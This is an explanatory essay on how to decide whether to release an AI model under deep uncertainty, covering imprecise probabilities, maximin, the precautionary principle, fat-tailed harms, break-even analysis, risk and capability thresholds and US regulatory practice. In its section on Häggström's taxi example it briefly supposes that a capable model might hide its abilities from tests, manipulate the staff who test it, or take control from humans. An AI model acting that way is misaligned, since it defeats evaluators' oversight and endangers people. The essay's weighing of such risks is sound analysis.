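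That leaves personal judgment, and judgments differ widely. In a forecasting tournament in late 2022, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction by AI before 2100 at 3%. The median "superforecaster", a person with training and a strong record in forecasting, put it at 0.38%. A quarter of the AI experts gave at least 12%, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave a figure at least 100 times smaller. The participants spent months trying to persuade one another, but few changed their minds.

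Forecasters' track records can't show whom to believe about very rare harms. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event. One always reports it, while the other never gives a figure below 1% and so would exaggerate a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000. A judge would need about 100 million forecasts to be fairly sure of telling the two apart by their scores under one common scoring rule, and about a trillion under another.

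Their conclusion is narrower than the title suggests. They object to governments limiting people's freedom, for example by restricting open releases of AI models, based on a probability estimate that those governments cannot justify to the people affected. They want policies that do good even if the risk is negligible, and they think restrictions on AI development would probably increase the risk. They accept that forecasts may help companies, so a developer could use a rough probability to decide about its own model, but a government would need more than that to overrule the developer.

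In a comment on the blog, then called AI Snake Oil, Aryeh Englander objected that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions are unnecessary, and that governments should also want policies that do good if the risk turns out to be high. Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on whoever wants to restrict freedom. That is a respectable political principle, but it doesn't follow from the unreliability of forecasts. Someone who put the burden on whoever creates the danger could accept all of Narayanan and Kapoor's evidence and reach the opposite conclusion.

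Another reader pointed out that even a reliable probability of catastrophe would not show how much a given policy reduces it. A developer needs to know how much its own release would change that probability. A risk researcher quoted by Marcus therefore starts from the decision and asks what probability would change it. In the illustrative table, the best option changes at about a 3.4% chance of failure and again at two thirds. Two people who estimate the chance at 5% and 60% should therefore both choose limited release, even though their estimates differ by a factor of 12, but people who estimate it at 3% and 4% should make different choices.

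### Choosing with a range of probabilities

An evaluator who cannot defend a single probability of failure can work with every probability her evidence allows, such as all those from 1% to 30%. Philosophers call these imprecise probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* notes that researchers use models of this kind in fields from statistics to behavioural economics.

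| Option | Expected utility at 1% | Expected utility at 30% |
|---|---|---|
| General release | 93 | −110 |
| Limited release first | 78.8 | 44 |
| Withholding | 0 | 0 |

The evaluator now needs a rule for choosing. Troffaes (2018) compares six in *Decision Making under Uncertainty using Imprecise Probabilities*. Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler gave the best-known rule its foundation in 1989. Under this rule, the evaluator finds each option's lowest expected utility over the range and picks the option whose lowest value is highest. The lowest values here are −110, 44 and 0, so she chooses limited release, which has the 44.

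Gilboa and Schmeidler derived this rule from axioms like those of expected utility, but with a weaker form of independence. Ellsberg's urn shows why they weakened it. A bet on black and a bet on yellow both have unknown odds, but if you toss a fair coin to choose between them, your chance of winning is exactly one third, whatever the mix of black and yellow balls. Someone who dislikes unknown odds can therefore prefer the coin toss to either bet, even while being indifferent between the two. The ordinary independence axiom rules out that preference.

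The rule's weakness is that the choice depends entirely on the pessimistic end of the range. If a colleague persuades the evaluator to raise that end from 30% to 70%, the lowest expected utilities become −390 for general release and −4 for limited release, and she must withhold the model. She then gives up an expected gain of 78.8 points at the optimistic end to avoid an expected loss of 4 at the pessimistic end. And if she could not defend 10% as an estimate, she may also be unable to defend 30% or 70% as a limit.

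Levi's rule is less demanding. The evaluator keeps every option that is best at some probability in the range and drops the others. General release is best below 3.4% and limited release above it, so she keeps both and drops withholding. She then has to choose between the two in some other way. If the range extended to 70%, she would have to keep all three options.

A looser rule, called maximality, drops an option only if some single alternative beats it at every probability in the range. Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues compare it with Levi's rule and the worst-case rule in *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons*. All three agree with expected utility when the range narrows to a single probability, but otherwise they can permit different options. The shorter first stage (+84 if the safeguards hold, −200 if they fail), which was not best at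 any exchange rate, is not best at any probability either. Levi's rule therefore drops it, but maximality keeps it because no single alternative beats it at every probability.

Leonid Hurwicz suggested in 1951 that the chooser should mix the best case and the worst. If the best case gets a weight of α,

general release = 93α − 110(1 − α)

limited release = 78.8α + 44(1 − α)

General release is the better choice only if α is above 154/168.2, or about 92%. An official who gives the best case half the weight, or even nine tenths, chooses limited release. The evidence does not determine α, so two officials with the same range can still disagree, but here only an extreme optimist would choose general release.

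These results also show which evidence would be useful. If tests established that the chance of failure is at least 4%, limited release would beat general release at every remaining probability, and all of these rules would exclude general release. To exclude limited release, a developer would need evidence that the chance of failure is below 3.4%. Evidence that only lowered the top of the range from 30% to 10% would not change the choice under the worst-case rule or remove any option from the list under Levi's rule.

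More evidence can also make a range wider, a problem known as dilation. Suppose the evaluator knows the chance that the safeguards will fail is exactly 10%. A contractor then installs an alarm that should sound only if they are going to fail, but she has no idea whether it is wired correctly or backwards. If the alarm sounds, either it works and the safeguards will fail, or it is backwards and they will hold. Her range for failure becomes 0% to 100%, and the same happens if the alarm stays silent.

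Under the worst-case rule she would choose limited release before hearing the alarm, for 68 points, but would withhold the model afterwards whatever she heard, because limited release could then be worth −40. She would therefore give up almost 68 points to avoid listening. This makes it awkward to justify staged release by what people learn from the first stage. Bradley defends imprecise probabilities against the problem of dilation. The evaluator could escape this case by sticking to a complete plan made beforehand, but she would then sometimes have to make a choice that the rule, applied afresh, rules out.

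### Harms with no upper limit

So far the worst outcome has been a loss of 600. Suppose instead that a release has a 1% chance of doing 1 million points of harm, a 0.1% chance of 10 million, a 0.01% chance of 100 million, and so on. Each possibility adds 10,000 to the expected loss, so the total grows without limit. Statisticians say that a distribution has a fat tail when the probability of larger losses falls this slowly. If each tenfold increase in harm were 100 times less likely, the expected loss would be about 11,111.

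Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, showed how fat tails can arise from ordinary statistical reasoning. Suppose shocks to people's consumption follow a bell curve. If people knew the curve's width, they could almost ignore the largest shocks. But they have to estimate the width from a limited record, so they must allow for the possibility that it is much larger than it looks. Averaging over the possible widths gives Student's t-distribution, which looks much like the bell curve in the middle but has fatter tails.

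Weitzman combined this with a standard assumption about utility, that the harm from each further loss grows without limit as consumption falls towards zero. The harm then grows faster than the probability shrinks, so the expected value of one more unit of guaranteed future consumption is infinite, and no finite amount of data makes it finite. He called this result the dismal theorem.

Weitzman tries an obvious response, which is to limit how bad things can get, but he shows that the result then depends on the limit. In his example, civilisation has a 0.5% chance of ending. If its survival is worth 1,000 times a person's yearly consumption, people would give up about 83% of their consumption to remove that chance. With a multiple of 100, roughly the usual figure for one person's own life, the same formula gives 33%. Nobody knows even the right order of magnitude for this multiple.

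William Nordhaus, who pioneered the economics of climate change, thought the theorem's assumptions too strong. In *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010), he points out that the theorem holds only if the tail is very fat or people are very averse to risk, and if utility falls without limit as consumption approaches zero. Such a utility function implies that the world should spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid even if the chance of a collision is one in 10 to the power of a million. In practice, societies accept a tiny chance of disaster when preventing it would ruin them.

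Nordhaus also argued that records from Antarctic ice put an upper limit of about 12°C on the warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. Weitzman (2009) had already replied to an earlier version of that critique in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique*. He argued that even if warming has an upper limit, the loss of welfare could be as large as the value of civilisation. He added that Nordhaus used the same kind of utility function in his own climate model. If that function gives absurd results for extreme losses, that is a reason to doubt the model's results too.

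Nordhaus also examined falls in output per person in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007, and found tails too thin for the theorem to apply. This is reassuring about wars and slumps but is weak evidence about extinction, because nobody would survive an extinction to record it in the data.

The economists Weitzman and Nordhaus both mention AI in passing. Weitzman lists "runaway computer systems" among other possible catastrophes, and Nordhaus lists "robotic enslavement". Neither estimates the risk, but Nordhaus offers a test that an evaluator of AI releases could use. The evaluator would include rarer and worse outcomes one step at a time and check whether the best choice stops changing.

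Suppose that, in the illustrative table, one failure in ten under general release causes a further loss of 6,000 points, one in a hundred a further loss of 60,000, and so on, with each loss ten times larger and ten times rarer than the last. With a 10% chance of failure, each step lowers the expected value of general release by another 60 points. The first step takes it from 30 to −30, below the value of withholding. If limited release keeps every loss to a fifteenth of that size, as in the table, each step lowers its expected value by 4 points, starting from 68. If a point represents one life, general release could kill a further 6 billion people at the seventh step, while limited release would still be worth 40 points.

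An evaluator who counts only people now alive can stop about there and should choose limited release. Her answer depends heavily on the assumption that the first stage contains even the worst failures. If she also counts everyone who might ever live, there may be no natural place to stop, and at the eighteenth step the expected utility of limited release falls below zero as well.

Even an infinite expected loss from release would not by itself show that the developer should withhold the model, because withholding could also risk catastrophe. The model might have helped to stop a pandemic, for example. When the expected loss is infinite under both options, expected utility cannot rank them. Weitzman raises the same problem for climate policy, where nuclear power and geoengineering may have fat tails too. Nordhaus also observes that Weitzman's dismal theorem does not include policies. This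 matters because a catastrophe that is equally likely whatever the developer does should not affect the choice, however terrible it is.

Narayanan and Kapoor compare arguments from infinite stakes to Pascal's wager, which says that any chance of an eternity in hell is reason enough to believe in God. They also worry about arguments from finite stakes. If billions of lives are at risk, a 1% chance of catastrophe would justify drastic measures, but they think the 1% estimate has no basis.

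### Break-even analysis

Regulators often face a harm they cannot measure. Many respond with break-even analysis, in which they ask how large the harm would have to be to change the decision.

Suppose the developer is confident that the chance of failure in the illustrative table is 2%, which puts general release 8.4 points ahead of limited release. If general release also has a cost that nobody has measured, such as the end of online anonymity, a cost above 8.4 points reverses the ranking. If the cost is itself uncertain, the break-even size depends on its probability:

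| Chance that general release causes the unmeasured harm | Size at which limited release becomes better |
|---|---|
| Certain | 8.4 |
| 1% | 840 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8,400 |
| 1 in 1 million | 8.4 million |

If a point is again one life, the last row describes a disaster that kills 8.4 million people. An evaluator who thinks that general release would add a one-in-a-million chance of something worse should prefer limited release. She only needs to know whether the added probability times the death toll is more than 8.4, not the exact value of either.

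Without a step like this, officials tend to treat an unmeasured harm as zero. The Center for Effective Government's *OMB Finalizes Changes to Regulatory Decision-Making* gives an example from 2001, when the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) was writing a rule on power plants whose cooling systems kill fish. The agency could put a price only on fish that people would have caught and sold, less than a fifth of those killed. It proposed a fairly strict standard to account for the other fish, but the White House office that reviews regulations made it adopt a weaker one with higher calculated net benefits.

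Cass Sunstein, who ran that office from 2009 to 2012, defends break-even analysis as a sensible way to decide with incomplete knowledge. A regulator who can't put a figure on a benefit may still know a lower or upper limit for it, or can compare it with benefits that others have valued, and this is often enough to decide. The analysis also shows which missing facts matter.

The law professors Jonathan Masur and Eric Posner object that the regulator can't decide from the break-even point alone. She must already have some idea of the size of an unmeasured cost to conclude that it exceeds 8.4. If she does, they think she should publish her estimate. If she doesn't, knowing the break-even point doesn't help her.

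The objection is strongest when the regulator's range includes the break-even point of 8.4. If she thinks the cost could be anything from 2 to 50, she has learned only that the choice depends on something she does not know. But if she thinks it lies between 50 and 5,000, limited release is better across the whole range, and publishing a single figure would add only an appearance of precision. She should still publish the range, because critics cannot check a bare statement that the cost "probably exceeds 8.4", and an official who had always wanted limited release could write that about any cost.

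### What US regulators do now

The 2003 version of Circular A-4, the US government's guidance to federal agencies, recommends a break-even analysis when unquantified benefits or costs are likely to be important. According to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*, the government replaced this version in 2023 but reinstated it in February 2025. The circular applies to agencies that write regulations, so a company that releases a model has no duty to follow it.

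Other recent instructions make the comparison less even. In October 2025 the reviewing office, the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), issued a memo on how agencies should justify repealing rules. *Streamlining the Review of Deregulatory Actions* encourages them to count even unquantified benefits, such as greater private freedom. In The Regulatory Review's *Another Blow to Regulatory Benefit-Cost Analysis* (2025), Stuart Shapiro, who once worked at OIRA, argues that the office is in effect being told to ignore good analysis showing that a repeal would be costly. On paper the memo is less one-sided, because it also tells agencies to quantify wherever they can. But it cuts the review time from 90 days to 28, or to 14 for rules that an agency considers plainly unlawful, which leaves OIRA little chance to check whether agencies have done so.

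A separate order requires agencies to repeal ten rules for each new one and to compare the costs imposed with the costs saved. Fraas, Lutter and Viscusi (2026) point out in *Another Trump Turn from Reaganism* that this comparison leaves out the benefits of regulation. They also describe an EPA rule of January 2026 on pollution from gas turbines. The agency had put a money value on health benefits for about 30 years, but declined to for this rule because it judged the estimates too uncertain. It cited doubts about how pollution spreads, how much illness it causes and what value to put on an early death. The published analysis gives figures for what businesses pay and save, but only describes the effects on health. A break-even calculation would have shown how many early deaths a stricter limit had to prevent to be worth its cost. It would still have needed a value for an early death, but not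 the other disputed estimates.

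## Is a precautionary rule coherent, and what would it say about release?

Officials who leave an unmeasured harm out of a calculation treat it as zero. A more cautious official might instead guard against the worst possible harm before counting any benefits. The simplest rule for doing this is maximin, which means choosing the option whose worst outcome is the least bad.

In the illustrative table, the worst outcome is −600 for general release, −40 for limited release and 0 for withholding, so maximin selects withholding. Maximin ignores probabilities, so it would select withholding even if the chance of failure were one in a billion and limited release were worth almost 80 points. A rule that compares each option's worst expected utility over a range of probabilities is usually less extreme. Stewart (2025), in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*, notes that the two rules coincide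 when the evaluator cannot exclude any probability.

### When maximin is reasonable

In 1975 John Harsanyi gave a counterexample to maximin. Someone with a terrible job in New York is offered a wonderful one in Chicago. Maximin requires her to stay in New York, because the plane to Chicago might crash.

The maximin case for withholding also depends on withholding being safe. Suppose either form of release would let researchers stop a pandemic that would otherwise do 1,000 points of harm. If such a pandemic is possible, withholding has the worst outcome and maximin selects limited release. Anyone who can describe an even worse result of limited release can then reverse the choice again, without any evidence that this result is likely.

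The philosopher Stephen Gardiner argued in 2006, building on John Rawls, that maximin is reasonable only under certain conditions:

- The decision-maker has no reliable probabilities.
- She cares little about gains beyond the minimum that maximin guarantees.
- The options she would reject have outcomes she could not accept.
- The threats she considers are realistic.

A model release meets these conditions only in part. Nobody has reliable probabilities for biological attacks, but there are rough figures for fraud and ransomware. A developer might care little about the 80 points from a successful limited release if the model only drafts slightly better emails, but not if it would speed up a treatment for heart failure. A loss of 600 may be unacceptable, but a loss of 40 probably isn't.

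Gardiner's conditions fit the choice between general and limited release better. Skipping the first stage gains only 20 points if all goes well, and risks losing 600 instead of 40. The conditions therefore support releasing in steps more strongly than they support withholding, provided that the first stage limits the harm from a failure.

### Peterson's impossibility argument

Laws and treaties usually express caution through the precautionary principle, which has no agreed wording. The version in the 1992 Rio Declaration, cited in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, bars states from using a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to put off cost-effective measures when damage could be serious or irreversible. Stefánsson (2018), in *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle*, considers this close to a truism, since no sensible rule would demand full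 certainty before acting. The dispute is about stronger versions that prescribe which option to choose.

Peterson (2006), in *The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent*, argued that no such version can be reasonable when a decision may have fatal outcomes. "Fatal" here means any outcome beyond some threshold of badness. The decision-maker has no exact probabilities, but she can judge that one outcome is likelier than another. Peterson's stronger proof has four premises:

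1. *Precaution.* If one option is sufficiently more likely than another to have a fatal outcome, the safer option is better. This applies only when the two fatal outcomes are equally bad and neither is negligibly unlikely.
2. *Trade-offs.* If a good outcome becomes less likely and a worse but non-fatal one more likely, some reduction in the likelihood of a fatal outcome makes up for this exactly.
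3. *Dominance.* If one option has an outcome at least as good as another's in every state of the world, the other is not better.
4. *Ordering.* The ranking of options is complete and transitive.

*Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?* (Boyer-Kassem 2017) illustrates the second premise with a gamble that has four equally likely results: gaining 10, gaining 5, losing 5 and losing 10. Moving ten percentage points of probability from the gain of 10 to the gain of 5 makes the gamble worse, and then moving ten points from the loss of 10 to the loss of 5 restores its value.

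A choice between two release plans shows the contradiction. Each could lead to a new drug, to nothing much, or to a pandemic that somebody starts with the model's help. The pandemic and the drug are both twice as likely under the second plan. The trade-off premise implies that the plans are equally good at some likelihood of the drug, while the precaution premise implies that the first plan is better however likely the drug is.

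Peterson keeps the other premises and gives up precaution as a rule for choosing, though it might still guide what people believe. Boyer-Kassem replies that the trade-off premise begs the question, because people who call an outcome catastrophic often mean that no ordinary benefit could make up for it, and the premise rules that out. Boyer-Kassem adds that the argument requires a full list of possible outcomes, while the precautionary principle matters most when nobody has such a list. Before scientists discovered that chlorofluorocarbons destroy ozone, for example, no regulator could have listed that outcome.

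Peterson's theorem therefore shows that we can't accept both the principle and trade-offs, not that the principle contradicts itself. But giving up trade-offs has a serious drawback, because a developer could then never accept a materially higher chance of catastrophe, even for a model that would cure most cancers.

### Two ways to soften the rule

Many defenders of the principle want to allow some trade-offs. Stefánsson considers two ways to do so and finds a problem with each. Stefánsson's argument uses a weaker trade-off condition than Peterson's. Better prospects for ordinary outcomes must sometimes be able to make up for or outweigh a non-negligible increase in the likelihood of catastrophe, but they never have to balance it exactly.

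One way is to ignore small differences in risk. Suppose a developer with eleven versions of a model ignores a difference of 0.1 percentage points but not a difference of one point. The first version has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, and each later version adds 0.1 points of risk and some extra benefit. The developer should then prefer each version to the one before it. But the eleventh version has a 2% chance of catastrophe, so the developer should also prefer the first version to the eleventh, which makes its preferences circular.

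The other way is to ignore any risk below a floor. This keeps the ranking transitive but can produce conflicting advice. Suppose the floor is 0.5%, and a company has a medical model and a coding model, each with a separate 0.3% chance of causing a catastrophe. A regulator can approve both if she reviews them one at a time, but must reject the pair if she reviews them together, because their combined risk is about 0.6%. Stefánsson points out that to avoid such conflicts, she would have to evaluate every product she will ever consider at once, which nobody can do.

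These results apply only where people can compare some likelihoods, as they often can for AI releases. A developer may have no numerical estimate of the chance of a biological attack but still be confident that publishing the weights makes one more likely than giving access only to vetted users would.

### Incomplete likelihoods and incommensurable outcomes

A defender might reply that the principle is meant for cases where some likelihoods cannot be compared and some outcomes are incommensurable. Peterson's proof seems not to cover these cases, because it assumes a complete ranking of options. Stewart extends the proof by asking only which options are acceptable in a given choice. An option can be acceptable because it is best, ties with another, or is incommensurable with another.

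One of Stewart's two theorems concerns a version of the principle that depends only on the total chance of catastrophe. An option is unacceptable if that chance is higher than under the alternative, and if the chances are equal, neither option is ruled out. Suppose one release plan has a 2% chance of killing a million people and a 1% chance of killing a billion, and another plan has these chances reversed. Both have a 3% chance of catastrophe, so this version of the principle permits both. But anyone who thinks it is better, other things equal, for the worse outcome to be less likely must accept only the first plan. Stewart grants that a defender could drop the clause about equal chances, which seems a small concession.

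The other theorem is harder to escape. Its version of the principle makes an option unacceptable if it is sufficiently more likely than the alternative to lead to a comparable catastrophe. Its trade-off condition is that the riskier option is still acceptable in at least one such case. These claims contradict each other even if the ranking of options is incomplete or intransitive, so a defender of the principle has to deny that the riskier option is ever acceptable in such a case.

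Appealing to incommensurability may weaken the case for precaution. If nobody can weigh a higher risk of catastrophe against faster medical progress, neither option is better. Under Sen's looser rule for such cases, the developer may choose either, including the riskier one.

Stewart's results allow caution to guide the choice among options that pass a weighing of harms and benefits. Stewart sketches a rule in which the evaluator first applies Levi's rule, which keeps every option that is best at some probability in her range, and then uses the worst-case rule to choose among those. With the earlier range of 1% to 30% for the chance of failure, this leads to limited release. If the range extends to 70%, withholding passes the first step and is chosen at the second. Caution can therefore lead to withholding, but only if withholding is best at some probability she takes seriously.

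### Avoiding catastrophe first

Someone who thinks this gives precaution too small a role could reverse the order. Paul Bartha and Tyler DesRoches proposed doing so in 2021 with *lexical* utilities, which rank options as a dictionary ranks words, using the second letter only when the first letters are the same. Stefánsson (2024), in *A trilemma for the lexical utility model of the precautionary principle*, sets out the rule. Each outcome has two utilities. The first, u₁, is −1 if the outcome is catastrophic and 0 if it is not, and the second, u₂, measures ordinary costs and benefits. The evaluator calculates an expected utility from each:

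EU₁ = p₁ × u₁(outcome 1) + p₂ × u₁(outcome 2) + …

EU₂ = p₁ × u₂(outcome 1) + p₂ × u₂(outcome 2) + …

She chooses the option with the highest EU₁, which is the one with the lowest probability of catastrophe, and uses EU₂ only to break ties. This rule satisfies all the axioms of expected utility except continuity, so it is consistent and never produces circular preferences. Bartha and Daniel Steel extended the rule in *Trade‐offs and the precautionary principle* (2023) to cases with several possible catastrophes.

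Suppose that in the illustrative table the loss of 600 is a catastrophe and the loss of 40 is not. Limited release and withholding then tie on EU₁, and limited release wins on EU₂ by 68 to 0. This result improves on maximin's, but it depends on limited release having exactly zero chance of catastrophe.

| Case | Chance of catastrophe: general release | Limited release first | Withholding | Choice |
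|---|---|---|---|---|
| The first stage catches every failure | 10% | 0 | 0 | Limited release |
| The first stage misses one failure in 100,000 | 10% | 1 in a million | 0 | Withholding |
| As above, but withholding may leave a pandemic unstopped | 10% | 1 in a million | 2 in a million | Limited release |

In the second case, the developer gives up 68 points to avoid an expected loss of less than a thousandth of a point. In the third, a difference of one in a million reverses the choice. The size of the benefits does not affect the choice in either case.

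Bartha and DesRoches defend the rule mainly as an accurate model of how people reason about precaution in actual cases. They also regard it as a useful approximation when probabilities and utilities are too uncertain for an ordinary calculation, and Stefánsson accepts that it may often work better in practice. The rule should work well for choosing between vetted access and open weights, because anyone can see which is riskier. It helps much less in choosing between release and withholding, where catastrophes could happen in quite different ways and nobody can say which risk is larger by one in a million.

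Stefánsson finds another difficulty with the line between catastrophic and ordinary harm. In a pandemic, a government might decide that the economic gain from avoiding a lockdown justifies a certain number of patients in intensive care, but that one more patient would be a catastrophe. If a single unreliable adviser then predicts one more patient, no economic gain can justify staying open. Making the line vague doesn't solve the problem. For each extra patient, some economic gain would justify the risk, so the government could move step by step to a policy with a plainly catastrophic number of patients. It would then have to prefer the policy it started with, which makes its preferences circular. If it avoids this by forbidding any choice where the line is unclear, it may have no permissible option.

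### Ignoring the smallest risks

The probability of extinction is a matter of degree, although extinction itself is not in the same way. Before physicists switched on the Large Hadron Collider in 2008, a few critics warned that it might create a black hole and end the world. Stefánsson thinks these warnings were almost certainly mistaken, but that they should perhaps have raised the estimated risk very slightly. Under the lexical rule, that slight increase would have been enough to cancel the experiment, however much physicists stood to learn.

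The obvious remedy is a probability floor below which the evaluator may ignore a risk. Smith builds one into the lexical rule in *How to Model Lexical Priority*. The evaluator deletes every outcome whose probability is below the floor, scales up the remaining probabilities so they add up to 1, and applies the rule as before. With a floor of one in 100,000, the developer in the table's second case can ignore the one-in-a-million risk and choose limited release.

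But the result can depend on how the evaluator divides up the outcomes. Smith imagines a pile of 10 million pills that look alike. Ten are poisoned and the rest cure headaches. The chance of picking a poisoned pill is one in a million, which is too high to ignore if the floor is one in 5 million. But if the evaluator treats each poisoned pill as a separate outcome, each has a chance of one in 10 million and she can ignore all ten. If she also lists every harmless pill separately, all the outcomes fall below the floor and she has no outcomes left to weigh. In the same way, a developer could divide a 1% chance of a biological attack among 2,000 combinations of pathogen and target and find each one negligible.

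Smith proposes ignoring abnormal outcomes, meaning those that would need special explanation, rather than improbable ones. Picking a particular poisoned pill at random needs no more explanation than picking any other pill, so dividing up the outcomes no longer affects whether the risk can be ignored. But some very small risks can then never be ignored. If a filter is known to let through one dangerous request in 10 million, such a lapse needs no special explanation, so the developer again has to give a tiny risk absolute priority. Stefánsson adds that a precise measure of abnormality still has a sharp cut-off, so a trivial change can still determine whether a risk is ignored or given absolute priority.

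Ignored risks also add up across releases. Suppose every new model has an independent one-in-1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, and every developer is allowed to ignore a risk of that size. The chance of at least one catastrophe is then about 9.5% after 100 releases (1 − 0.999^100) and about 63% after 1,000. To keep the total for 100 releases below 1%, the limit for each would have to be about one in 10,000. But no company controls how many models its rivals release. The total might be lower than this calculation suggests, because successive models may share a weakness and a new model often replaces an old one. Numerical limits in company policies and state laws also let risks add up if they apply to one release at a time.

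### A taxi at an opening bridge

Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, argues that AI companies are taking risks that no sensible person would accept in daily life. In the paper's example, a taxi reaches a bridge that is starting to lift. The driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but has a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. Any sane passenger would refuse. Häggström compares the driver to Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who was about to release GPT-5. The release would benefit many millions of people but also carried some risk of an AI that takes control from humans and perhaps kills everyone.

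Häggström acknowledges that nobody knows the probability of disaster for an AI model, and that both the benefits and the possible losses are far larger than in the taxi. Another difference is that the driver asked his passengers. Häggström thinks these differences strengthen the duty of restraint. OpenAI released GPT-5 that month and no such disaster followed, but this is weak evidence that the risk was small, since a release with a 1% risk of disaster would still have had a 99% chance of ending well.

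Whether the gain is modest compared with the risk depends on the probability. Suppose people now alive have 40 years left on average. A 1% chance of death then takes an expected 146 days from each of them, which is absurd for a saving of five minutes. A one-in-a-million chance takes 21 minutes, and a useful model could plausibly be worth more than that loss to an average person. Häggström is wary of relying on such calculations when probabilities are tiny, but notes that a one-in-a-million chance of killing 8 billion people still amounts to 8,000 expected deaths. He puts the current risk in double-digit percentages, and would require developers to show that the risk is small before they release a model.

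Häggström doubts that developers' present tests can prove a model safe. No finite set of tests covers every situation a model will meet, and a capable model might hide its abilities. Staff also have to use a model to test it, so a model that is dangerously good at manipulating people could do harm before anyone has measured that ability. Later tests may solve some of these problems, but a strict demand for proof of safety would currently stop any release that Häggström thinks could be catastrophic.

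The best reply is that waiting is dangerous too. Häggström reports that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson would accept a 2% chance that continued AI development leads to extinction, because other things also threaten humanity and AI might save us from them. Suppose a passenger in the taxi is badly injured, and a five-minute delay would raise her chance of dying by five percentage points. Waiting would then add 0.05 expected deaths, and jumping with four people in the car would add 0.04. An expected-utility calculation that counts only deaths would favour the jump.

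Häggström answers that nobody should apply a 2% limit to each release separately. If every new model carried that risk, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after 35 releases. Even if 2% were acceptable for AI development as a whole, a delay might be worthwhile, because the alternative to releasing now is often releasing later.

About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI would prevent a tenth of these deaths as soon as it arrived, delaying it by a year would lead to 6 million more deaths. Lowering the chance of extinction from 2% to 1.9% would save 8 million lives in expectation, even counting only people now alive. On these invented figures, the delay is worthwhile if developers reduce the risk by at least 0.075 percentage points during that year. If they make no progress on safety, or a rival releases an equally dangerous model in the meantime, the delay leads to those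 6 million deaths without lowering the risk.

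## Do thresholds, marginal-risk tests and regret rules avoid the problem?

Comparing six million deaths from a delay with a slightly smaller chance of extinction requires estimates of both. Developers and legislators mostly use rules that seem to need less information. They set limits on risk or on a model's abilities, count only the harm a release adds to existing dangers, or prefer reversible steps. Economists also have a rule that minimises regret and needs no probabilities. All of these rules still depend on how much harm a given benefit is worth, though the people who apply them often don't say so.

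### Limits on risk and on ability

A risk threshold limits the probability and size of harm. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, give examples from older industries. In American aviation, a failure that would stop an aircraft from flying and landing safely must have a probability of at most one in a billion per flight-hour. British nuclear regulators treat a yearly risk of death above 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public as unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. When a risk falls between two such limits, many industries require operators to keep reducing it until the cost of reducing it further would be "grossly disproportionate" to the benefit.

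AI companies mostly use capability thresholds because they can test what a model does more reliably than they can estimate the harm it will lead to. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* points out that the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind specify what each company must do as its models improve, but include little about who may use them. A developer whose model crosses a threshold must add safeguards, but it still has to decide whether to open the model to 20 partners or to everyone.

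Koessler and colleagues want companies to combine the two kinds of threshold. A company would first decide how much risk is acceptable, then work out the level of ability at which its models would exceed that risk, and base most release decisions on whether a model reaches that level. They would not let a risk threshold settle any decision by itself, because estimates of AI risk are too unreliable. Exceeding a risk threshold might instead require the company to notify its board or run more tests.

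Suppose the developer in the illustrative table rules out any option with more than a 1% chance of losing over 500 points. General release has a 10% chance of losing 600, so the developer must drop it. Limited release and withholding both pass, so the developer still needs another rule to choose between them.

A sharp limit makes small changes in the evidence matter a great deal. At a 1% chance of failure, the developer may choose general release, which is worth 93 points. At 1.1%, general release is worth 92.3 points, but the developer must choose limited release, which is worth 78.7. It gives up 13.6 points because general release became 0.7 points worse. The same limit would allow a plan with an 80% chance of losing 499 points.

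A developer might accept such jumps to get a rule that its staff cannot reinterpret when they are keen to launch. Koessler and colleagues count this as an advantage, since a company that sets its limit in advance will find it harder to declare any risk acceptable afterwards. But the company then has a reason to produce a low estimate. The remedies Koessler and colleagues suggest include using outside assessors and asking different people about different stages of an attack, so that no single assessor controls the final figure.

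The 1% limit also needs a justification. Under expected utility, general release is better than limited release only if the chance of failure is below about 3.4%. A 1% threshold would be right if skipping the first stage gained about 5.7 points instead of 20, or if failure were 1,980 points worse under general release than under limited release, instead of 560. Anyone who picks 1% without looking at the benefits is still acting as if one of these figures, or another pair of values that gives the same threshold, were correct.

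Regulators in other industries have set risk thresholds by looking at the risks people accept in daily life, copying another industry or weighing costs against benefits, according to Koessler and colleagues. Most seem to have copied another industry. A threshold based on everyday risks already includes a judgment about benefits. People accept the risk of driving, for example, because driving is useful, and its benefits may be quite unlike those of an AI model. Thresholds also vary enormously. For an accident that kills 1,000 people, British rules on transporting dangerous substances allow a yearly chance of one in a million, while Swiss rules for fixed installations and tunnels allow one in 100 billion.

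Maritime regulators weighed benefits by using airlines' revenue to estimate how much benefit aviation provides for each death it risks, then applying the same ratio to ships. Koessler and colleagues doubt that this would work for AI, because much of the value of a scientific advance never appears in the developer's revenue. In their own scheme, a company may leave a capability threshold where it is, even if the estimated risk is too high, because the capability is so beneficial. That is sensible, but it means somebody weighs the benefits against the risks without a stated rule for how much benefit justifies a given risk.

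The effect of a threshold also depends on how a company divides up its risks and the period over which it measures them. American regulators once allowed rocket launches a risk of 30 in a million from each of three dangers: debris, toxic gas and blast. They later replaced these limits with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three. An AI company with separate 1% limits for biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control could run a total risk of almost 3% without exceeding any of them. A limit on harm within 12 months would not cover a biological weapon that takes several years to build.

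### Fifty deaths or a billion dollars

California's SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition includes no numerical probability. It determines which dangers a large developer must address in its published safety framework, but does not prohibit a release.

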